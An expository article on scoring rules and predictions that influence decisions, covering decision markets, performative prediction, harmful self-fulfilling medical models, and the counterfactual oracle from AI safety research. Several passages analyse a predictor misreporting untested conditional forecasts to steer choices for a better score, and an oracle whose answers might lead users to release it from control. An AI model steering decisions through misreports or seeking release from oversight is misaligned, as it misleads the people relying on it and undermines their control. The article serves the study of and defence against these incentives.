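# Choosing the best action from predictions that influence the choice

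## The decision-maker, the predictor and the score

A person or organisation choosing between several actions can ask a forecaster what would happen under each, then take the action with the best forecast. Decision theory and game theory treat this as a problem of incentives. The forecaster earns a reward for accuracy, but accuracy is harder to reward here than in ordinary forecasting because the forecasts influence which action the decision-maker takes, and only the forecast for that action can be checked. Nobody observes what the rejected actions would have produced. A forecaster who wants a high score may therefore gain by steering the choice towards an action whose results are easy to predict, even when a better action is available.

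The problem first came up with prediction markets. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a probability for that event. Companies have run these markets among their own staff, and a manager who trusts the prices will soon want to ask about events that depend on a decision the company hasn't made yet. A broadcaster with one free slot might open a market on whether show X would draw ten million viewers and another on whether show Y would. Only one show will air, so only one market can pay out on a real result. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) uses the name "decision markets" for mechanisms that select one action from a set based on forecasts of the consequences. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) credits the formal decision problem to a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

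AI safety researchers came to the same problem through a long-standing proposal to build capable AI systems that only answer questions, often called "oracle AI". They hoped that a system with no goals of its own would be both useful and safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system of this type, called Scientist AI, but acknowledges that its answers would still affect the world by informing users who act. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a system that honestly predicts the consequences of actions but does not make predictions in order to influence outcomes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, mentions a preference for worlds that are easier to predict as one hidden goal that could emerge in such a system. Most of the theory applies equally to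 a paid human adviser.

### The model

The decision-maker has an action set, a finite list of options from which it must take exactly one. The predictor is whoever reports the probabilities. (Papers often call the decision-maker the principal, and the predictor an expert, agent or forecaster.) Things happen in this order:

1. The decision-maker announces the action set, a decision rule and a scoring rule.
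2. The predictor reports a conditional prediction for every action: a probability distribution over outcomes, given that the decision-maker takes that action.
3. The decision rule turns the whole report into a choice, and the decision-maker acts on it.
4. One outcome occurs, and the predictor receives a score that depends on the report, the action and the outcome.

The predictor reports a probability p(o | a) for outcome o under action a, and believes the probability is q(o | a). A report is honest if p equals q for every action and outcome. An honest report can still be wrong if the predictor's beliefs are wrong, although many of the models assume for simplicity that the predictor knows the true probabilities.

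Conditional predictions are also used outside this theory. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects future average temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution. The paper also identifies an assumption that much of the theory needs: for any given action, the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on the prediction. This means the prediction can affect the outcome only by influencing which action the decision-maker takes. A pessimistic prediction about a marketing campaign breaks the assumption if the staff read it and stop trying.

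The most natural decision rule is the max rule, which is to take the action whose predicted distribution the decision-maker likes best. In Hudson's version, the decision-maker only needs a consistent way to rank any two distributions and some way to break ties, not a number for every outcome. The max rule is deterministic, so the same report always leads to the same action, and the other actions have no chance of being taken and producing data.

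A small example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, is enough for most purposes. There are two actions, A and B, and each either succeeds or fails. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The decision-maker wants success and follows the max rule, and the predictor knows both probabilities. If the predictor reports them honestly, the decision-maker takes A. The resulting success or failure is evidence about the report of 0.5 for A, but it doesn't test the report of 0.25 for B. A report of 0.05 or 0.45 for B would also have gone untested.

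Some proposed remedies use several predictors at once. Analyzing them involves looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of reports where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a predictor a score based on its report and the outcome that occurs. Most of the literature uses one of two rules. We first consider a single event with no actions involved, and let p be the reported probability that it happens.

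The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened:

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The Brier score, or quadratic score, is the squared error with a minus sign:

Brier score = −(1 − p)² if the event happens, −p² if it does not.

The log score and the Brier score are both zero for a fully confident forecast that comes true and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Someone who reports 0.25 gets a log score of −1.386 if the event happens and −0.288 if it does not; the Brier scores are −0.5625 and −0.0625. The rules differ most at the extremes, where a predictor who reports probability zero for something that then happens gets −1 under the Brier score and −∞ under the log score.

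The statistician's interest in such formulas began with weather forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with first looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the general property in 1956. Both rules are in everyday use. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks its participants by Brier scores and its rival Metaculus by log scores. The log score is also, with the sign reversed, the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out. (Waghmare and Ziegel write both scores as penalties, so their signs are the opposite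 of those above. Nothing of substance depends on it.)

### Why honesty is optimal when reports change nothing

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest report, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. In both definitions, the probability of the event doesn't depend on the report.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the predictor believes the event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

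q × (−(1 − p)²) + (1 − q) × (−p²) = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the first term on the right. That term is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so the honest report, p = q, is the unique best one. The second term depends only on the event.

For the log score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so the honest report is again the unique best one. With a belief of 0.25, an honest report has an expected log score of −0.562, compared with −0.655 for exaggerating to 0.1 and −0.693 for hedging to 0.5.

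The linear score is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses it as an example of an appealing rule that is not proper. The linear score encourages predictors to overstate their confidence. For example, if a predictor believes an event has probability 0.25, its expected score is 0.625 for reporting 0.25 and 0.75 for reporting zero.

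A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose the predictor gets one point if the outcome it called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. With a belief of 0.25, any report below 0.5 has the same expected score of 0.75, so the honest report is optimal but not uniquely so. The same problem arises with conditional predictions, where the score may not depend at all on what the predictor reports about actions nobody takes.

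### Predictable outcomes score better

Return to the second term in the Brier calculation, −q(1 − q). An honest predictor cannot remove it. It is the price of the event's own uncertainty, and it varies a good deal from one event to another. The log score has a counterpart, q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an honest predictor the expected scores are:

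| Probability of the event | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.25 | −0.562 | −0.188 |
| 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.090 |
| 0.01 | −0.056 | −0.010 |

The four predictors in these rows are equally honest and well informed, and differ only in what they have to predict. The rows for 0.1 and 0.9 would be identical, because near-certain failure is worth as much to the predictor as near-certain success.

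No strictly proper rule gives every honest predictor the same expected score. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether an event has probability 0.25 or 0.75. A predictor who cannot see the coin believes 0.5 and has to give one report for both cases, while a predictor who sees the coin can give the best report for each. Under a strictly proper rule the best reports for the two cases differ, so the single report does worse on average. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general result that, under any strictly proper rule that meets a mild technical condition, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities, so it cannot be constant.

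Hudson goes further, writing that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the distribution of outcomes is more extreme. This is true of the log and Brier scores when there are two outcomes, but not of every strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery note that a rule stays strictly proper if you add a bonus that depends only on the outcome. If the Brier score is increased by one point whenever the event happens, an honest predictor's expected score becomes q². This is lowest when the event is certain not to happen, even though the outcome is then entirely predictable. The decision-maker can therefore change which outcomes the predictor favours, but only by building its own preferences over outcomes into the score. Hudson focuses on symmetric rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't require the decision-maker to do this.

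Weather forecasters have long known that some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, which makes it hard to compare forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up skill with intrinsic predictability. Meteorologists usually correct for this with a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, so they can weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. Still, weather forecasters can't change the weather to make it easier to predict.

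### When the prediction changes what happens

McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, if a navigation service announces that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. In some such situations there is still a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it.

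Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that when forecasts influence outcomes, there are two ways to predict well: learning, which fits the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which moves the world to a state where forecasts do better. A predictor who advises on a choice steers by changing which action the decision-maker takes.

Whether a predictor would steer depends on what it maximises. The theory assumes that it maximises its expected score and takes its own influence into account. This is a natural assumption about a well-paid consultant, but it is less obvious for an AI system trained to fit past data, where the outcomes are already settled. Hudson lists several ways the assumption could still come to hold for such a system: it might search over possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, developers or markets might select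 among systems by their track records, or a habit learned on historical data might carry over to a setting where predictions have effects. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training on a fixed dataset and never letting the effects of a deployed prediction feed back into training. Their safety argument depends on this requirement and others, and they give no completed algorithm for one of its main steps, separating facts from things people have merely claimed.

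The two-action example creates a conflict for a predictor that maximises its expected score. An honest prediction has an expected log score of −0.693 if the decision-maker takes A and −0.562 if the decision-maker takes B. Under the Brier score, the figures are −0.25 and about −0.19. The predictor therefore expects a better score from B, even though the decision-maker is twice as likely to succeed with A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor removes this kind of conflict under the max rule.

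## Single predictions that influence their own outcome

In the two-action example, the predictor gains by steering the choice between A and B, and the same incentive appears when it publishes a single probability for a single event. Suppose a newspaper prints a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the true probability of a run becomes f(p). The function f describes how readers would react to each number the newspaper might print. The theory assumes that the predictor knows f and that whoever pays for the forecast does not.

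A fixed point is a report p for which f(p) = p. Since the predictor's belief depends on what it publishes, the natural standard of honesty is that the report is a fixed point, meaning that the predictor still believes it after publishing it.

### When an accurate prediction exists

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. At p = 0 the true probability can't be below the report, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes. If the slope of f also stays below some number less than one in absolute value, so that the true probability changes by less than the report does, Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point.

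Economists worried about predictions that influence their own outcome long before anyone studied them with scoring rules. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon in one paper and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another used fixed point theorems to show that accurate public forecasts can exist.

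As Morgenstern worried, there may be no correct forecast when f is discontinuous. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always occurs. A forecast of 0.5 or less therefore makes the outbreak certain and any higher forecast prevents it, so no forecast is correct. The example depends on a very sharp reaction. If the forecaster were even slightly unsure of the authorities' threshold, f would be continuous and would again have a fixed point.

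Randomising also helps. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true probability is p + 0.01 for reports up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 for reports above it, so every report is off by 0.01. A predictor who tosses a coin to choose between reporting 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. Only someone who treats the two nearly identical reports differently could detect a mistake.

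Perdomo proves that a predictor can always learn to make forecasts of this kind from experience, for any f. The predictor runs an existing algorithm that adjusts each new forecast to correct for past errors, and records the forecasting rule it used in each round. Afterwards it forecasts by picking one of those rules at random. The algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to make the algorithm's error large, so it also holds when the public reacts to the forecast. With good algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

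### The best-scoring report is usually wrong

An accurate report may exist without earning the best score. Suppose the probability of a run is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p when the newspaper prints p. That probability is 0.2 if the newspaper prints 0 and 0.6 if it prints 1. The only fixed point, and so the only accurate report, is 1/3.

It is easier to work here with the Brier loss, which is the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better. The expected loss has the same two parts as before, inaccuracy and uncertainty, but now both depend on the report:

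expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

For this f the sum simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is smallest at p = 0.

| Report | True probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |

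The newspaper does best by printing that a run is impossible, even though the chance is still one in five once that forecast is published. It accepts a penalty for being wrong because the forecast calms depositors and makes the outcome easier to predict.

Lowering the report by 0.01 from the fixed point adds only about 0.00004 to the inaccuracy part, because that part grows with the square of the error, and takes about 0.0013 off the uncertainty part. A small lie therefore improves the score except in special cases, for example if the fixed point is exactly 0.5, where uncertainty is at its peak and a small move hardly changes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these cases are negligible. If someone draws f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. This holds for every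 twice differentiable, strictly proper scoring rule.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the outcomes that this prediction produces. They call it performatively optimal if no alternative would do better when each prediction is judged on the outcomes it would produce. In the example, 1/3 is stable and 0 is optimal. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

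Repeated retraining leads to the stable prediction. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, starts by printing 0, and then each year prints the previous year's frequency of runs. Its first five forecasts are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, and each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1/3. It never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause, so it doesn't discover that printing 0 would score better.

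When there are several fixed points, the one that retraining reaches depends on where it starts. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast p makes the probability of a run f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining ends at 0.1 from any forecast below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any forecast above it. A newspaper that minimises its expected Brier loss directly would instead print that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054. Printing 0.1, which is accurate and leaves the bank fairly safe, has a higher expected loss of 0.09.

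Researchers disagree about which kind of prediction to aim for. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable predictions can be far from optimal, and develop methods for minimising the loss directly, taking the prediction's influence into account. The gap can be large. In Perdomo's example with the jump, the coin-tossing predictor has an expected loss of about 0.25, the worst available, while a flat report of 0 or 1 has a loss of 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions, because a reader can rely on a fixed point but not on a report chosen for its influence. Their view seems better for someone who wants advice. A low loss is worth pursuing directly only if it measures something the decision-maker wants, and an accurate forecast of a bank run has a low loss even though the outcome is bad.

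### How far off the report can be

For the Brier score and two outcomes, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. At a best-scoring report between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected loss is zero, which rearranges to

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5).

The error equals the strength of the forecast's influence, f′(p), times the report's distance from one half. If |f′| never exceeds L, the error is at most L/2. If L is also below one, the report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the fixed point. The running example has L = 0.4 and reaches both limits, with an error of 0.2 and a distance of 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar bounds for any number of outcomes and for other differentiable scoring rules.

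They also ran simulations to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and a straight-line f, the worst case matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the error shrank again, partly because f then comes close to making any forecast come true. With five outcomes, they drew 1,000 random linear functions, and the computation finished in time for 948 of them. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities, was 0.10, and the average distance to the fixed point was 0.15. The bound based on slope alone was far too pessimistic here. These are toy functions, and nobody knows how strongly real forecasts move real outcomes. The figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived f.

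### Changing the scoring rule

A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are two outcomes. Consider a rule that pays

e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens, e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if it does not,

for some positive number k. For a predictor with a fixed belief q, the expected payment is e^(kp)(1/k + q − p), which is highest at p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. When the report has influence, the best report between the extremes satisfies p − f(p) = f′(p)/k, and a large k makes the error small. In the running example, k = 10 leads to a report of 0.4 and a true probability of 0.36, while k = 40 leads to 0.35 and 0.34. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules like this one to prove that, for any limit on the slope of f and any tolerance, some scoring rule keeps every best-scoring report within that tolerance of the truth.

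This payment scheme is impractical because its stakes vary too much between questions. With k = 40, a misreport of a given size lowers the predictor's score almost 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human forecaster would have far more money at stake on some questions than on others, and an AI system trained on such a score might learn very little about the low-stakes questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule with this guarantee, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, so a different formula would not solve the problem.

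The rule also makes the predictor prefer some fixed points to others. An honest predictor's expected payment is e^(kq)/k, which rises with q, so in the bank-run example it would rather correctly predict a run than correctly predict no run. A mirror-image rule reverses this preference, so a decision-maker who knows which outcome it fears could pick the version that favors the other outcome, at least when there are only two.

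Even the approximate guarantee fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any limit on the predictor's influence, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when the influence is small, that level shrinks no faster than the influence does. Most practical forecasts have more than two outcomes, so this result is a bigger limitation of the exponential rules than their awkward stakes.

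### Audits and a second predictor

Another approach is to audit the predictor. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty grows as the report moves away from b, the probability the event would have had without any forecast. Chan studies two kinds of influence. In the drift model, the true probability moves a fraction α of the way from b towards the report. The running example uses this model with b = 1/3 and α = 0.4. In the reversion model, an extreme forecast pushes the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home.

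Audits reduce the lie but don't eliminate it. If the expected audit penalty is (K/2)(p − b)² on top of the Brier loss, the best report in the running example is 0 without audits, 0.278 with K = 2 and 0.321 with K = 10. It approaches 1/3 as K grows but never reaches it, because the penalty has zero slope at the honest report and so a tiny deviation adds almost no penalty. Chan proves that in both models, unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1, no strictly proper scoring rule makes reporting b optimal, however large the penalty for failing an audit.

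Paying the predictor a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy does work. The audit penalty is then the only thing its report can change, so it reports b. Many professionals work under a similar arrangement, with a salary and the threat of an investigation. But an auditor who can tell how far a report is from the true probability must already know a good deal about that probability. Chan acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. The target b is also a problem in the reversion model because it is not a fixed point. If b is 0.9 and the predictor reports 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.644.

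Hudson proposes replacing the auditor with other predictors and a zero-sum scoring rule, which gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. One designated predictor publishes its forecast first. The others see it and then submit forecasts that stay hidden until the outcome is known. All the predictors know f.

By the time the others report, the public forecast p has already fixed the true probability at f(p). They can't influence anything, so an ordinary strictly proper score makes each of them report f(p). The first predictor's expected payment under the Brier score is then

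−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)) + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = −(p − f(p))².

The uncertainty terms cancel because an outcome that is easy to predict is equally easy for every predictor. In the running example, a first predictor who reports 0 now expects −0.04, while one who reports 1/3 expects zero. With any number of outcomes, the first predictor chooses a fixed point if one exists.

However, every fixed point gives the first predictor the same expected score. In the bank-run example, that score is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the predictor has no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open. Hudson considers the argument that bad outcomes will rarely be fixed points because a decision-maker who foresees one will try to prevent it, but doesn't regard it as robust. Whether a fixed point is an equilibrium also depends on the order of play. If a random draw decides whose forecast becomes public,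 then for any fixed point other than equal probabilities for all outcomes, there is some continuous f under which it stops being an equilibrium.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

Medicine has the clearest examples of predictions that look accurate and leave people worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with good survival prospects, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are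 the ones it helped.

The harm can go unnoticed, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that when everyone is treated, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, the slow group stays at 60% and the fast group falls to 20%, so overall survival drops from 50% to 40%. Doctors commonly judge such models by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the policy has widened the survival gap between the groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

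The AUC measures ranking and ignores whether the probabilities are right. Checking the probabilities would reveal a change in this case, since the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, if a model's probabilities are right both before and after deployment, each group either gets the same treatment as before or gets a different one that does not change its outcomes. The probabilities in a good warning should be wrong after deployment, because people act on the warning and change the outcome.

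Retraining would hide the evidence again. If the hospital refits the model to the new data, the model predicts 20% survival for the fast group, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 20% survive. The prediction is now a fixed point and is accurate in every sense defined so far, but the patients are still worse off than before the hospital had a model.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a rule denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. Stem-cell transplant recipients might fall below the threshold, and their survival might then worsen because they no longer get ECMO. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no data to show it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the point to patients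 who would have died anyway. The prediction changes only how their deaths come about, but doctors still lose the chance to learn from the outcome.

Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to the aim of finding forecasts that make themselves true, because we usually want a prediction of high risk to prevent the outcome it predicts. They discuss employment offices that use predictions of long-term unemployment to allocate places on training courses. Swiss data suggest that high-risk workers have been less likely to get into the most effective courses, although they stood to benefit most. An office that withholds places from people with high predicted risk will see its predictions confirmed, and may conclude that it could not have helped them. The office can at least discover a mistaken prediction of low risk when the person stays unemployed.

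Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of a medical model to be a randomised trial that gives some doctors access to it and others no access, then compares how their patients fare. Such a trial measures the effect of giving doctors the model, which accuracy scores do not. It does not settle what the model should predict. Zezulka and Genin argue for predicting what would happen to each person under each option, including the options that person will not get.

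## Predictions for each action, and why honest reporting fails

Asking what would happen under each option also avoids a more basic problem, that a single forecast may have no correct value. Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient dies with probability 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any report above 70% makes the true probability 20%, and any other report makes it 90%, so no report is correct. If the hospital kept retraining the predictor on its latest results, the predictions for these patients would swing back and forth across the threshold.

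A predictor that minimises its expected Brier loss does best by reporting exactly 70%. The unit then withholds the care, and the expected loss is

(0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13.

A lower report is further from the true probability of 90%, so its loss is higher. A higher report triggers the care, which cuts the true probability to 20% and raises the loss to more than 0.41. The report with the lowest loss is therefore the most pessimistic one that still leaves the patient without care.

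The hospital could instead ask for two numbers, the chance of dying with extra care and the chance without it. The answer "20% with, 90% without" is correct whatever the unit decides.

### When a correct conditional prediction exists

The two-number answer works because the forecast influences the patient's survival only through the choice of care. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast invariance. If F is the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome, the condition is

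P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the predictor publishes F. The forecast still changes how often each action occurs, and so it still changes the overall death rate. It doesn't change the death rate under each action.

Making a prediction for each action also fixes the outbreak forecast from the last section. No single probability was correct, but it is correct to predict that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Boeken and colleagues mention a different solution from Covid-19 forecasting in Germany and Poland, where forecasters predicted only a short time ahead so that policy changes had little time to affect the results.

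A conditional prediction is observationally correct if it gives the true probabilities for every action that has some chance of occurring after the predictor publishes it, and counterfactually correct if it gives the true probabilities for every action that has no chance of occurring. Which actions fall into each group depends on the prediction itself, because it influences the choice. If the intensive care unit reads the honest report and always provides extra care, the report is observationally correct if the 20% figure is true and counterfactually correct if the 90% figure is true.

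Boeken and colleagues' first theorem identifies when correct conditional predictions are sure to exist. Suppose that all anyone knows about a situation is a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The following four statements are then equivalent:

- Every system that fits the diagram has an observationally correct conditional prediction.
- Every system that fits the diagram has a fully correct one.
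- Every system that fits the diagram is forecast-invariant.
- In the diagram, the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

Blocking every path is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose a company may run either of two marketing campaigns, and its staff read the forecasts for both. Each campaign succeeds with probability 0.8, unless the forecast gives 0.8 for either one, in which case the staff relax and the probability drops to 0.5 for both. A forecast that gives 0.8 for a campaign is wrong about that campaign, and a forecast that gives 0.8 for neither is wrong about both. The staff's reaction is a path around the action, and one such path is enough to build an example of this kind.

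The example depends on the staff reacting abruptly to the forecast, though. If their effort varied smoothly with it, Brouwer's theorem would again guarantee a fixed point. So when a forecast affects the outcome other than through the action, a correct prediction may still exist, but it is no longer guaranteed, and the incentives to distort a single forecast return. A similar problem arises when the action set leaves too much detail open, because the forecast can influence how the decision-maker fills it in.

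A hidden common cause of the action and the outcome can also break forecast invariance. If doctors tend to give extra care to patients who look frail, a forecast that leads them to give it to everyone changes the mix of patients who receive it. The death rate among treated patients then changes even though the care works as before. The hospital needs a prediction of what extra care would do to a given patient, which can differ from the death rate among the patients who got it.

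### Predicting what happens if nobody reads the prediction

An earlier proposal from AI safety research conditions on just one possibility, that everyone ignores the prediction. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a question-answering system is so capable that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it from their control, and that it would then receive the highest possible reward. They look for a reward under which the system would still give useful answers.

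Their design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. The system writes down its answer.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, that an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic process waits for the true outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. If no erasure occurs, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

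The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score if one occurs. The answer can't change that probability, because a random draw decides whether an erasure occurs. It also can't change the outcome it is scored against, because nobody reads an erased answer. This makes it an ordinary forecasting problem in which honesty is optimal, so the system reports what it expects to happen if its answer goes unread. The system gains nothing by persuading the users to release it, since it earns no reward when they see the answer. The argument assumes that the system cannot tamper with the automatic scoring.

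Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when no prediction was published. A published prediction was partly self-fulfilling, changing the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted value. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error went to zero in those episodes but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6 without a prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that raises the profit to 7.8. The only published prediction that would come true is 10.5.

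Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions because anyone who reads the answer is no longer in the world it describes, and knew this when asking. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. An investor who wants to know next year's profit gets the wrong number, but someone who asks about coming dangers in order to prevent them may want exactly this kind of answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant of the oracle in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so people can still read every real answer. Bengio and colleagues instead ask what will happen once people have read the prediction. Where several predictions would come true, they leave the choice between them to explicit, audited rules.

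A decision-maker with several options needs more than a forecast of what happens when everyone ignores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody still gives the treatment and records the result. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

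The counterfactual oracle is honest because a random draw determines when it gets a score, and its answer can't influence that draw. Under the max rule, however, the report determines which of its predictions the decision-maker will test.

### Lying about the action that nobody takes

Suppose the intensive care unit now receives both probabilities and provides whichever treatment has the lower predicted death rate. It then scores the predictor using the Brier loss on the prediction for that treatment. An honest predictor reports a 20% chance of death with extra care and 90% without, so the patient gets the extra care and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

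A predictor can do better by reporting a 95% risk of death with extra care and 90% without. The unit then withholds the care, so the true risk is 90% and the predictor's loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false figure of 95% doesn't add to the loss because no patient receives the care that would disprove it. Of every 100 such patients, 70 die because of the false report.

With conditional predictions, an honest answer exists, but it still isn't the one that scores best. The lie is also harder to catch than the single report of 70%, which would look too low after enough deaths. The conditional predictor forecasts a 90% death rate without extra care, and 90% of patients die. Its forecast for patients who get extra care is wrong, but the hospital's records won't show the error unless some patients get that care.

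In the two-action example, the predictor can report 0.2 for A and an honest 0.25 for B:

| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (honest) | B | 0.25 | −0.562 | −0.188 |

Any report for A below 0.25 would do equally well. The predictor gains about 0.13 in log score or 0.06 in Brier score, and the decision-maker's chance of success halves. The size of the predictor's gain has no particular relation to that of the decision-maker's loss. If there were also an action certain to fail, the predictor could achieve almost the highest possible score by making that action look slightly better than the others.

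The predictor doesn't always have a reason to lie. With two outcomes and a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, an honest predictor expects a better score the further the chosen action's success probability is from one half. The predictor therefore ranks the actions in the same order as the decision-maker if all of them are more likely than not to succeed, and in the opposite order if all of them are more likely than not to fail. When the probabilities fall on both sides of one half, the predictor prefers the action whose probability is further from it, so it prefers 0.8 to 0.3, but 0.3 to 0.6. The conflict is worst when even the best option will probably fail, as when choosing between long-shot research projects.

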